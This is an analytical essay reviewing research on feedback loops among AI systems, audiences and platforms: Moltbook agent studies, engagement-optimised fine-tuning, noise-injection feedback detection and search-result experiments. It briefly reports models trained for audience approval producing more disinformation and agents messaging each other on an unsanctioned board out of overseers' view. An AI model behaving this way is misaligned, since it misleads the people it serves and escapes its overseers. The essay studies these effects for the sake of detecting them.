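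The gap was clear when the judge and author had seen the same number of earlier rounds. It was not statistically significant when one had seen more than the other, but the study used so few essays that it could have missed a smaller gap. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, though the annotators' scores rose in its later rounds too. Both models are old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current agents. A fresh judge is still an easy and useful check. An evaluation should run for as many rounds as the agent will run in practice and measure things nobody asked the agent to improve, as the tweet experiment did with toxicity.

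### Training on the audience's approval

The effect lasts longer if a company trains its model on what the audience liked. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, this way. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. The simpler training method used the version that the majority preferred, and the other, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for false claims and other harms.

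The abstract reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The audience preferred the trained Qwen model's posts to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, which is 7.5 points above an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of Qwen's posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. But the same training lowered Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%. Elsewhere the abstract pairs results from different models, putting Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation.

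El and Zou repeated everything with a second simulated audience, which had demographic profiles instead of biographies. The trained models won its approval at least as easily, but the harms were less consistent:

| Harm | Average change, audience with biographies | Average change, audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | +10% | +19% |
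| Disinformation in campaign statements | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |

*Averages over two models and two training methods, relative to the untrained models.*

Some of these increases are probably due to chance. The untrained Qwen model, which no audience had yet influenced, spread disinformation in 1.66% of its posts in the first set of experiments and 2.70% in the second. Qwen's largest increase in sales misrepresentation, 57%, was from about 9 pitches to 15. The audience's approval changed by only 0.08 points in that test, so greater success with the audience can hardly explain the extra misrepresentation. The evidence is strongest for populism, which rose for both models with both audiences and was common enough to measure well.

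People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 pairs (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This confirms the gain in approval, but it doesn't show that human feedback would have produced the same harms. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details.

The experiment creates a direct feedback loop, because the model was trained on its own output after the audience filtered it, but the loop runs only once. The "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about would require rivals that keep adapting to each other, and in their simulation neither the audience nor a competitor changed in response to the trained model.

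Companies run such loops with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot model on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that developers repeatedly updated to increase engagement, and reports a strong upward trend in engagement over nine months. The model sometimes refused harmless requests, preached or overused emoji, and the developers corrected these problems in later versions. But developers can only correct side effects that somebody measures, and a small rise in false claims is much harder to notice than too many emoji.

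### Which Moltbook accounts were acting alone?

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only, though people could watch. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that many of the agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools. An agent that remembers what it read on Moltbook could therefore carry it into other work.

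It soon became unclear how much of this the agents were doing on their own. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found the site's database open to anyone. About 17,000 human accounts controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, and a person could post as any agent. Two agents that seem to be influencing each other may therefore have the same owner.

Li tried to separate autonomous from human-influenced activity by timing. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals. It woke them every four hours or more on Moltbook to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 0.1,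 0.2, 14, 0.1 and 5.6 hours have the same mean but give about 1.4. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to be classified. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

The idea is sensible, but the thresholds don't fit how the agents work. An agent that wakes on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time has a coefficient of √(1 − *p*). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits, so a more selective agent fails the test even when no human is involved.

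A bigger problem is that the site went down for 44 hours during the study (one set of dates in the paper implies 68). If an agent posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, that single long gap would put its coefficient above 1 however many posts it made in the two weeks, and Li would count it as human-influenced. The published method removes only gaps of less than a second.

Regular posting doesn't show that an account is autonomous either. The accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post only six times a day. Some of these accounts may have been simple scripts on a timer.

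Li's main evidence for the classification comes from the site's restart, when owners had to log their agents in again and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But the gap would tend to make any account that had also posted before the shutdown look irregular. Li also contradicts this evidence by saying that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart because the autonomous agents came back first.

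Li traced six viral themes, including the religion and the talk of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, a random four would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The open database and the human marketing accounts behind some viral screenshots are better reasons to suspect that people were involved.

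Timing worked much better for detecting coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, almost all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those from other accounts, so a search for repeated text would probably have missed them.

### Following a post down the replies

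To see how far a first post's influence reaches, Li examined 267 threads that contained at least one reply to a reply. The measure was mainly the average number of words:

| Position in the thread | Started by a "human-influenced" account | Started by an "autonomous" account |
|---|---|---|
| First post | 119 | 67 |
| Reply to the post | 65 | 68 |
| Reply to that reply | 16 | 38 |

Li fitted exponential decay curves to these averages and reported half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 replies. Li concluded that conversations between agents settle into a common character regardless of what started them, and that attempts to manipulate them may therefore be self-limiting.

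The averages don't show this. They are nearly equal at the first reply, but by the second, replies in one group are more than twice as long as in the other. A half-life doesn't describe the right-hand column either, because the values there don't fall at the first step. Word count is also a weak measure of influence, since a one-line reply can agree completely with a long post.

Even if the replies had converged, the agents might still have a large effect on each other. In an invented example, two agents alternate messages, and each message carries over 70% of the hostility in the one before, plus some that depends on its writer. The effect of a single hostile opening falls to 24% of its original strength after four replies and 3% after ten, so anyone looking for traces of it would soon find none. Yet the loop gain is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one agent's owner instructs it to be ruder from now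 on, the lasting increase in its hostility will be 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 times what the instruction alone would have caused.

A one-off push dies away in any loop with a gain below 1, even one that greatly amplifies a lasting push. It also dies away if the agents ignore each other. Telling these cases apart would require changing what one agent writes, preferably at random, and comparing the replies.

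### Other studies of the same site

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents influence one another beyond a single thread and found what they call "interaction without influence". They compared an agent's own posts from before and after it commented on a post (for example, the 20 before and the 20 after) and measured whether the later ones were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. On average they were not, and the results were similar when the researchers replaced that post with a random one from the same day. Agents also didn't move towards the style or subjects of their own most upvoted posts.

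That phrase is too strong for what they tested. A reply has to respond to what it answers, but they didn't measure influence within a thread. Averaging over 20 posts would also shrink an effect lasting only two posts to a tenth of its size. The test of upvotes was weak because votes were so unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. For most agents, the difference between a "successful" post and an "unsuccessful" one must have been a vote or two at most.

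The result is more convincing for the site as a whole. The average content of Moltbook's posts soon stabilised, but individual posts did not become more alike over time. In the simulation, by contrast, three models sharing a database all ended up writing nearly the same sentence about Bitcoin. Those models had the same task and read half of everything in each round, whereas Moltbook's agents had different instructions and owners, and each presumably saw only a small part of the site.

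Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce them. Both studies could be right, because an agent might post more often after upvotes without changing its subject, or adopt a community's format while the average meaning of its posts stays the same. But neither study controlled what the agents read, so a community's agents might also resemble each other because their owners gave them similar instructions.

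Evidence from Chirper.ai, an older network of AI agents, is similarly ambiguous. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that a commercial detector recognised the network's posts as machine-written more easily over time. The paper suggests that agents reinforce each other's style, but a change in the underlying models could have had the same effect.

Moltbook also showed little sign of feedback between pairs of agents. In Ning Li's data, when one agent had commented on another's post, the second had commented on one of the first agent's posts in only 1.09% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because Li had only 11.6% of the site's comments and many return comments would be missing. The figure also excludes authors' replies to comments under their own posts. It would not capture loops through several agents, or through owners who read the site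 and changed their agents' instructions.

### How behaviour spreads through a network

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what happens when many are connected. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that minor changes to the agents or their connections can dramatically change how the group behaves, and that dangerous feedback loops can arise when systems adapt to each other.

A small change in how often agents repeat an error, or in how many agents read it, can determine whether the error dies out or keeps spreading. Suppose five agents read each message containing the error, and each has an 18% chance of repeating it. Each such message then leads to 0.9 more on average, and a single error produces about ten messages in total before it dies out. If the chance is 22%, each message leads to 1.1 more on average, and the error can keep spreading until it runs out of new readers.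 Keeping the chance at 18% but increasing the number of readers to six has almost the same effect.

The two kinds of agent would be hard to tell apart if tested in isolation. An evaluator would need about 1,600 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 18% and 22%. Even knowing both rates precisely wouldn't be enough to tell whether the error spreads, because that also depends on how many agents read each message.

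Counting readers requires knowing which agents can reach each other, and a map of the intended connections can be incomplete. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR).

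## Detecting feedback by adding random noise

Investigators can sometimes read the messages that AI systems exchanged, but more often they have only each system's outputs over time. Suppose two search assistants begin to recommend the same dishwasher within a day of each other. One may have picked up the other's answers from the web, or both may have drawn on the same new review. The outputs look alike in both cases, but changing one assistant's answers would change the other's only in the first case.

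### Two assistants and one news story

Granger causality and transfer entropy are two standard tools for finding influence in such records. One series Granger-causes a second if the past of both predicts the second better than the second's past alone. Transfer entropy measures how much the first series' past reduces uncertainty about the second's next value when the second's own past is already known, and it can also capture non-linear relationships.

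A shared source can mislead both. Let *x* be how favourable each day's news about a dishwasher is. Assistant A reads the news on the same day, assistant B reads it a day later, and neither ever reads the other:

aₜ = xₜ + noise

bₜ = xₜ₋₁ + noise

Suppose the news and both noise terms each have a variance of 1 and are independent of each other and from day to day. B's past doesn't help predict B, so the prediction error has a variance of 2. Yesterday's output from A reflects yesterday's news, and using it cuts the error variance to 1.5. A therefore Granger-causes B, and the transfer entropy from A to B is about 0.2 bits a day. In the other direction, both measures are zero. An analyst would see a clear one-way influence from A to B, although A's output has no effect on B.

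Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. An analysis that leaves breathing out can find a false link between the other two. In *Measuring Information Transfer*, Schreiber, the physicist who introduced transfer entropy, found a stronger flow of information from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a sleeping patient with apnoea, but added that both could be responding to some external trigger.

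If the analyst can identify and measure the shared source, including it in the calculation can remove the false link. In *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025), transfer entropy between two variables wrongly suggested a link until the calculation included the third variable that drove both. AI systems have many possible shared sources, including news, product reviews, overlapping training data and a common underlying model, and missing one may be enough to produce a false result. More elaborate tests don't necessarily help. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) examined a variant that also analyses the data backwards in time, and found that this variant could not rule out a hidden common cause either.

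A hidden intermediary is a less serious problem. If A influences B only through a forum that nobody measured, the analysis may detect a real influence but show it as a direct link.

These tools can also miss real links. In one of Elvira's simulations, each of five variables influenced the next, and a standard Granger test found every link when the measurements were accurate but only 38% of them at the highest level of measurement noise. Any automatic score of how favourably a text describes a dishwasher would add this kind of noise.

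### Changing the prediction at random

A randomised experiment avoids the shared-source problem because the news can't affect random choices. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to software that repeatedly makes predictions about the same items. It illustrates feedback with a simplified search engine whose classifier predicts whether a result is news. The classifier has learned that news results get many clicks. If the search engine features results that the classifier rates as likely to be news, they get more clicks, and the classifier then rates them as even more likely to be news.

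*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a less obvious way for feedback to arise. A team builds a classifier, intended only for offline analysis, that predicts whether a search query has commercial intent. One of its inputs is how much advertisers are expected to pay per click. Then the engineers who serve ads hear about the classifier and start fetching more candidate ads for queries with high scores. More ads compete for those queries, so clicks cost more, which raises the scores further. Sculley and colleagues would call the ad engineers undeclared consumers. A team that doesn't know about such consumers can't test for the feedback by switching off their part of the system.

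Wager and colleagues define feedback by comparing two versions of tomorrow's prediction for an item. One is the prediction the model makes after publishing today's, and the other is the prediction it would have made if it had not published today's:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

Here ŷ is the prediction, the brackets show what the model published the day before, and ∅ means it published nothing that day. Strictly, ∅ means the model never published any predictions, but the simpler definition works if only the latest prediction matters, which Chamandy and colleagues explicitly assume. Nobody can observe both versions of ŷ, because the model either published a prediction the day before or didn't.

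The most direct experiment would be to withhold predictions some of the time, but other software may depend on them, and it may be unclear what that software should do without them. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number ν to each prediction before publishing it. If tomorrow's predictions tend to be higher for the items that received positive noise today, the published predictions must have affected the model's inputs, because the noise could not otherwise affect tomorrow's predictions. This works even when nobody knows how the published predictions affected those inputs.

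### The estimate and its margin of error

The simplest case is linear feedback, in which publishing a prediction adds a fixed fraction β of it to the next one:

ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ₊₁[∅] + β(ŷₜ + νₜ)

The noise is independent of ŷₜ and of whatever would have happened without feedback. Its covariance with the next prediction is therefore β times its own variance, and dividing by that variance gives the estimate:

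β̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, νₜ) / Var(νₜ)

This is the slope from an ordinary regression of tomorrow's predictions on today's noise. If 90% of an item's score would carry over from one day to the next without feedback, and feedback adds 0.05, a regression on today's predictions instead would give a slope of 0.95, with no way to tell how much of it came from feedback.

β is the loop gain over one period, and it combines every route that completes the trip in that time. Even a route through an unknown team's software counts. Slower routes don't. If the model makes daily predictions and some of the influence returns through retraining six months later, β leaves that part out. An operator who kept a record of the noise could look for it by regressing much later predictions on it.

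For *n* independent cases, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

√( Var(ŷₜ₊₁) / (n × Var(νₜ)) )

where Var(ŷₜ₊₁) is the natural variance, meaning how much the next predictions would vary from case to case without the added noise. Suppose it is 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 (and so a variance of 0.01), and there are 100,000 cases. The standard error is then √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.0158. A true slope of 0.05 is about three standard errors from zero, and a conventional test at the 5% level would detect it nearly nine times out of ten.

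| Standard deviation of the noise | Cases | Standard error | Slope of 0.05, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.016 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 100,000 | 0.008 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10.0 |

*Natural variance of 0.25 throughout.*

Doubling the noise improves detection as much as quadrupling the number of cases. A loop gain of 0.05 is quite harmless, since it amplifies a lasting change by only about 5%. A large system could therefore detect feedback well before it became serious, with noise much smaller than the natural variation in its predictions.

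### Using what today's prediction already reveals

The simple estimate treats all the variation in tomorrow's predictions as noise, although most of it is predictable, since an item that scores high today will usually score high tomorrow. Wager and colleagues therefore estimate the average next prediction for each value of today's, subtract it, and relate only the remainder to the added noise. This reduces the natural variance in the formula to the part that today's prediction can't explain.

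If today's prediction explains 80% of the variance in the example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The standard error then falls from 0.0158 to 0.0071, which puts the slope of 0.05 seven standard errors from zero instead of three. Having five times as many cases would give the same improvement.

In the linear case, the operator doesn't need to get this average exactly right. The noise is independent of today's original prediction, so subtracting the wrong function of that prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Subtracting a function of the published prediction would bias it, because the published prediction contains the noise. The operator therefore has to keep a private record of the original predictions.

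### Feedback that starts at a threshold

Feedback need not be proportional to the prediction. The ad engineers might fetch extra ads only for queries with a predicted probability above 50%. To allow for this, Wager and colleagues replace β with an unknown function *f*, so that publishing a prediction *y* adds *f*(*y*) to the next one. They estimate it in three steps:

1. Publish noisy predictions and record both the original predictions and the noise.
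2. Estimate the average next prediction for each value of the original. This average includes ordinary trends as well as feedback.
3. Subtract that average from the actual next predictions, and find the *f* that best explains what is left. For each case, the explanation is *f* at the published value minus the average of *f* over all the values that the noise could have produced.

The subtraction in the last step removes the trends because they don't depend on the noise a case received. In practice, Wager and colleagues build *f* from smooth curves, with an optional jump, so that ordinary regression software can fit it.

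An invented example shows why the extra work can matter. The classifier reports log-odds, a scale on which 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. Publishing a prediction above 0 raises the next one by 0.4, and publishing one below 0 has no effect. About 5% of predictions fall within half a unit of the threshold. The linear estimate averages over all cases, so it is roughly 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which is 1.3 standard errors from zero with 100,000 cases. A linear test would probably miss this feedback, even though it is large for every query that crosses the threshold.

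Nearly all the information comes from cases with predictions close to the threshold of 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a prediction of −0.05 across the threshold 31% of the time, but a prediction of −0.3 only about once in 700. A system with few predictions near the threshold would need many more cases or larger noise. Knowing in advance where the threshold is also helps.

Adding noise reveals only how the feedback effect differs between one published value and another. If publishing predictions raised all later predictions by the same amount, the experiment would not detect the increase, however many cases it included. Wager and colleagues deal with this by setting the average feedback to zero, which they acknowledge is arbitrary.

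### A real classifier with simulated feedback

Wager and colleagues call their main test a pilot study on a predictive model that a search engine was using. The model was about to be more closely integrated with other predictive systems, and there was some concern that this could create harmful feedback loops. The test used the model's real log files, but the researchers added simulated feedback to the historical data, so the study doesn't show whether the live system had any feedback.

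The data contained about 100,000 cases. Half were used to fit the classifier and the other half for the simulation, which ran for five periods with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. About half a dozen rules generated the feedback. Under each rule, if a certain feature was high and the published prediction was above 0, that feature rose by a random amount in the next period.

These rules made the test harder by violating the method's assumption that feedback is additive, meaning that it depends only on the published prediction. Here it also depended on the features, so two cases with the same prediction could receive different boosts, and no function *f* could describe the feedback exactly. Wager and colleagues compared their estimate with the best additive approximation, which they could calculate because the simulation also gave them the predictions without feedback. They called the fit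 "not perfect", but their estimate recovered the general shape of the curve.

They allowed for a jump at 0, where they had good reason to expect one, and this helped the method. Their error bars, which came from only ten resamplings of the data, are rather uncertain. They remark that feedback of this size might not be a concern yet, but they chose the rules, so its size is no evidence of how much feedback the real system has.

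Six further simulations used entirely artificial data and additive feedback, which the theory assumes. The estimates were close to the truth in all six, including one with no feedback, but they were less accurate at high probabilities, where there were few cases.

### The price of randomising

Whoever runs this experiment has to control the system's output and send the noisy version to every consumer. Chamandy and colleagues stress that the other engineering teams must never see the original predictions. If one team used them, any feedback through its software would not depend on the noise, and the estimate would leave it out. Researchers outside the company usually can't change its output, though a browser extension can change what consenting users see.

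Noise also makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated year of weekly predictions and a feedback slope of 0.3. Each week they used the noise to estimate the feedback, then subtracted that estimate before publishing the next predictions. Without correction, feedback caused a lasting error. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the corrected predictions were at first about as bad as the uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but erratically. A standard deviation of 0.7 was about right, while 1.3 made the early predictions poor without much later benefit. The simulated feedback was linear and the true model was known, which made correction much easier than it would be in practice.

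Operators may also refuse to add noise out of concern for users' welfare or to keep their service valuable (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*). A lender who randomised credit scores would be setting interest rates partly by chance.

Their paper examines what can be learned from existing records instead. They study the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts, for example whether a low credit score makes a borrower more likely to default. In general, this effect cannot be estimated from the records of a model that always makes the same prediction for the same inputs. Every borrower with the same characteristics received the same score, so the effect of the score cannot be separated from the effect of the characteristics.

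Feedback can sometimes be detected without adding noise. If a lender acts on a yes-or-no prediction, borrowers just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but receive different treatment, so comparing them shows the prediction's effect near the cut-off. Extending the result to other borrowers requires further assumptions. In all of these cases, somebody must have recorded the predictions when the model made them, which is easier than randomising.

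*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that uses less randomness but interferes more with the model's predictions. The method divides the possible inputs into bands and gives each band a fixed prediction, whatever the model would have predicted, then swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. For example, a lender might approve applications from one income band and reject those from the next, then reverse this, and check whether more applications come from a band while the lender is approving them.

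The method deliberately gets some cases wrong, which would be unacceptable in many settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues have tried it only on artificial data and on real datasets with simulated feedback. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. That is up to 20 times the rate implied by their 1% significance level, though they describe it as low. The method failed completely on a dataset of card payments in which only 0.17% were fraudulent.

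Their comparison with ordinary monitoring is more useful. Many companies already use drift detectors, which raise an alarm when incoming data change. One detector that tracked the data detected simulated feedback well but couldn't distinguish it from other changes. Another, which tracked the model's errors, never detected it, because feedback doesn't always increase errors and sometimes reduces them. All of these methods rely on data that are still changing, so they can fail once a loop has settled. Added noise doesn't have this weakness if the settled system still responds to small changes.

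### When cases influence each other

The standard error formula assumes that the cases are independent. On the web they often aren't, because pages copy one another and compete for the same places in search results. Statisticians call this interference, and it can change both what an experiment measures and how precisely it does so.

Suppose 5% of any change to a prediction feeds back into its own item, and 40% of any change to the average prediction feeds back into every item, perhaps because other writers adopt the system's general tone. The random noise averages out to almost exactly zero over 100,000 items, so the shared effect barely changes and the experiment measures a slope of 0.05. But if a new version of the system raised all its predictions at once, the loop gain would be 0.45. The lasting effect would be 1.82 times the original change, compared with the 1.05 times estimated from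 the experiment.

Competition causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If items compete for a fixed number of places, an item that gains attention takes it from others. The experiment could again give a slope of 0.05, even though raising every prediction by the same amount would change nothing. In both cases the estimate is correct only for a change to one item, but predicting whether a new model will start a harmful loop requires the effect on the whole system.

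Giving the same noise to a whole group of related items, such as all queries about dishwashers, partly solves this problem. The estimate then includes effects within each group, but not those between groups. It is also less precise, because items in the same group no longer count as separate tests. If the 100,000 cases form 1,000 groups of 100, and the natural variation of items in the same group has a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.0158 to 0.052. The slope of 0.05 could then not be distinguished from zero. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spill-over effects to future work.

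### A version for text

A search assistant publishes sentences, so an operator can't add a small random number to its output. But the assistant often has several equally good ways to say the same thing, and the operator could have it choose between them at random. The following design is hypothetical.

An operator first lists unrelated topics and writes two accurate, equally clear wordings for each. One topic might be how dishwashers dry plates, with a choice between "leftover heat" and "heat from the final rinse". For each topic, a coin toss decides which wording the assistant uses in all its answers for the next month. Afterwards, the operator asks other companies' assistants about each topic and counts how often they use each wording. If, across topics, they use the wordings selected by coin toss more often than the alternatives, then the published answers influenced them. A shared source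 can't explain the difference, because the coin tosses didn't depend on it.

The wording has to stay the same within a topic. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so without this rule, answers to different people would put both wordings on the web, leaving little difference to measure.

Suppose other assistants would use either wording about half the time. With 1,400 topics, split equally by the coin, and one answer per topic, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 2.7 percentage points. The operator could detect a difference of 8 points, such as 54% against 46%. Asking the same questions before the experiment would help in the same way as conditioning on today's prediction. If the earlier answers explained three-quarters of the variation, 350 topics would give the same precision. Using a phrase that nobody else uses as the marker would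 require even fewer topics, but the phrase might be less natural and so less likely to spread.

So far, the experiment measures influence in only one direction. To test for a loop, the operator would lift the month's restriction on its assistant's wording and ask it about the same topics again. If the assistant now favoured the wordings selected by coin flip, its earlier answers would have influenced its new ones. The operator would have to make sure that this influence came through the web or other systems, and not through saved conversations or instructions left over from the experiment.

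Interference between topics would remain a problem. Two topics about kitchen appliances might share pages, and an assistant that learned to prefer plain wording in one answer might use it in many others. Treating related topics as one group would help. The result would apply only to wording, and a recommendation might spread more easily than a phrase, or less easily if other assistants check it against reviews. To test recommendations, an operator could randomise the order of two equally rated dishwashers, but that would affect the manufacturers' sales.

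*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) reports a similar experiment on human readers. In a randomised trial, the researchers added scientific content to Wikipedia and then looked for its influence in research papers. They concluded that putting ideas into Wikipedia leads scientists to use them more in the literature. The new articles averaged 4,400 views a month and clearly influenced what chemists wrote about the same topics, according to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Thompson worked. The trial compared adding material with not adding it, a larger change than choosing between two wordings, and it measured influence only from Wikipedia to research papers. But it showed that researchers can randomise text on a public website and find the effects in what other people write.

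## Measuring a search engine's influence from outside

Adding noise to a search engine's output normally takes the operator's cooperation. But a browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser, can rearrange the results page there. If enough people agree to install one, researchers can run a randomised experiment on Google without Google's help.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a quantity that such experiments can help measure. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

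P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

*U* is the group of users and |*U*| is the number of users in it. *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what that user would do if the platform took action *f*, such as introducing a new ranking. "dist" is the distance between the two, and E averages it over random variation. The formula then averages this distance over all users, and "sup" takes the largest average that any available action could produce.

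A platform has no single performative power, because an investigator has to choose the users, the behaviour and the actions. On a video site, an investigator could look at how long viewers watch a certain genre, or at what kind of videos creators make. The definition doesn't require anyone to decide which market the platform competes in, which is notoriously difficult for free online services.

Testing every possible ranking is impossible, but an experiment on a few rearrangements gives a lower bound on the largest possible change in behaviour. If one rearrangement changes behaviour by 0.2 on average, the largest possible change is at least 0.2.

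The bound can also be low because an experiment compares group averages, in which opposite changes cancel. Suppose a new order leads 30 people in 100 to click a result they would have ignored, and 30 others to ignore it when they would have clicked. The average stays the same, so the experiment finds no effect, although the definition counts all 60 people. A small measured effect therefore can't show that a platform has little power, though a large one can show that it has a lot if the investigators allow for sampling error. Allowing for it is particularly important if they report the largest of several estimates.

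### Swapping search results with Powermeter

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension called Powermeter for *An engine not a camera*. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly chose how to arrange the results page. It could keep the original order or swap the first result with the second or third, and some arrangements also involved ads or shopping boxes. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, producing about 57,000 queries.

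Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Combining a lower position with ads or shopping boxes cut them by 66%. The effects on Bing seemed larger, but participants made too few Bing searches to measure them well.

The 66% figure is an average over only the searches for which Google naturally displays ads or boxes, so the 24-percentage-point difference from the first figure doesn't measure the effect of the boxes alone.

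These percentages are relative to the clicks the first result normally gets, but the theorem Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use for their lower bound is stated in absolute click rates. If people normally click the first result in 40% of searches (an invented figure), a 42% loss lowers the click rate by about 0.17, so Google's performative power over clicks on that result is at least that much.

The choice of arrangements came from a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The experiment's swaps of one or two places are milder, so it probably understates how much Google's conduct could affect a rival's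 traffic.

Participants averaged around 700 searches each, which makes the results much more informative about these people than about the public. Powermeter also changed the arrangement from one search to the next, so it measured only immediate reactions. If Google permanently demoted a useful site, people might learn to scroll further, or the site might rewrite its pages to regain its place.

### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

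Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used an extension to test the effect of AI Overviews. They recruited people in the United States who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer, and 1,065 took part for up to two weeks each in January and February 2026. Chance assigned every participant to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google's normal results, including any AI Overviews.
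- 374 people saw the same page without AI Overviews. The extension removed them and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people had their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

According to PPC Land, the paper appeared on 3 April 2026 and its latest revision on 17 June. In the latest version, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links to outside websites by 39.8% and increased the share of searches without any such click by 34.5%. The figures in the April draft were 38% and 33%. Both versions describe the same experiment. In their summary of the later results, Agarwal and Sen don't explain why the figures changed.

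The change is small compared with the uncertainty. In the April draft, people who didn't see AI Overviews made 7.6 more outside clicks over two weeks on the affected searches than people who did, who averaged 16. The 95% margin of error on that difference was about 4 clicks.

The April draft also gives the figures behind the percentages:

| Type of search | Outside clicks per search, overview shown | Outside clicks per search, overview hidden | Effect of the overview |
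|---|---|---|---|
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | −47% |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 | none detected |
| All searches with an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| Searches without an overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | none detected |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | −19% |

*For searches without an overview, both groups saw Google's normal page.*

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was about half the headline figure. A publisher's loss depends on how often searches on its subjects trigger an overview.

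The percentage change also depends on the direction of the comparison. A fall from 0.61 to 0.38 is a loss of 38%, but a rise from 0.38 to 0.61 is a gain of about 60%. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data* mistakenly reports that clicks rose by 38% after the researchers removed the overviews.

Searches without an overview are a useful check. The extension did not change those pages, and the two groups' clicks on them did not differ significantly, so it is unlikely that one group was more inclined to click in general.

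An overview at the top of the page roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Powermeter found a similar drop, 42%, when a result moved down one place, so losing the top position could explain much of the first result's loss. It explains the fall in total clicks on outside websites less well, because in Powermeter's swap another website moved up and could gain clicks. Researchers could separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the space it occupies by putting something uninformative in its place.

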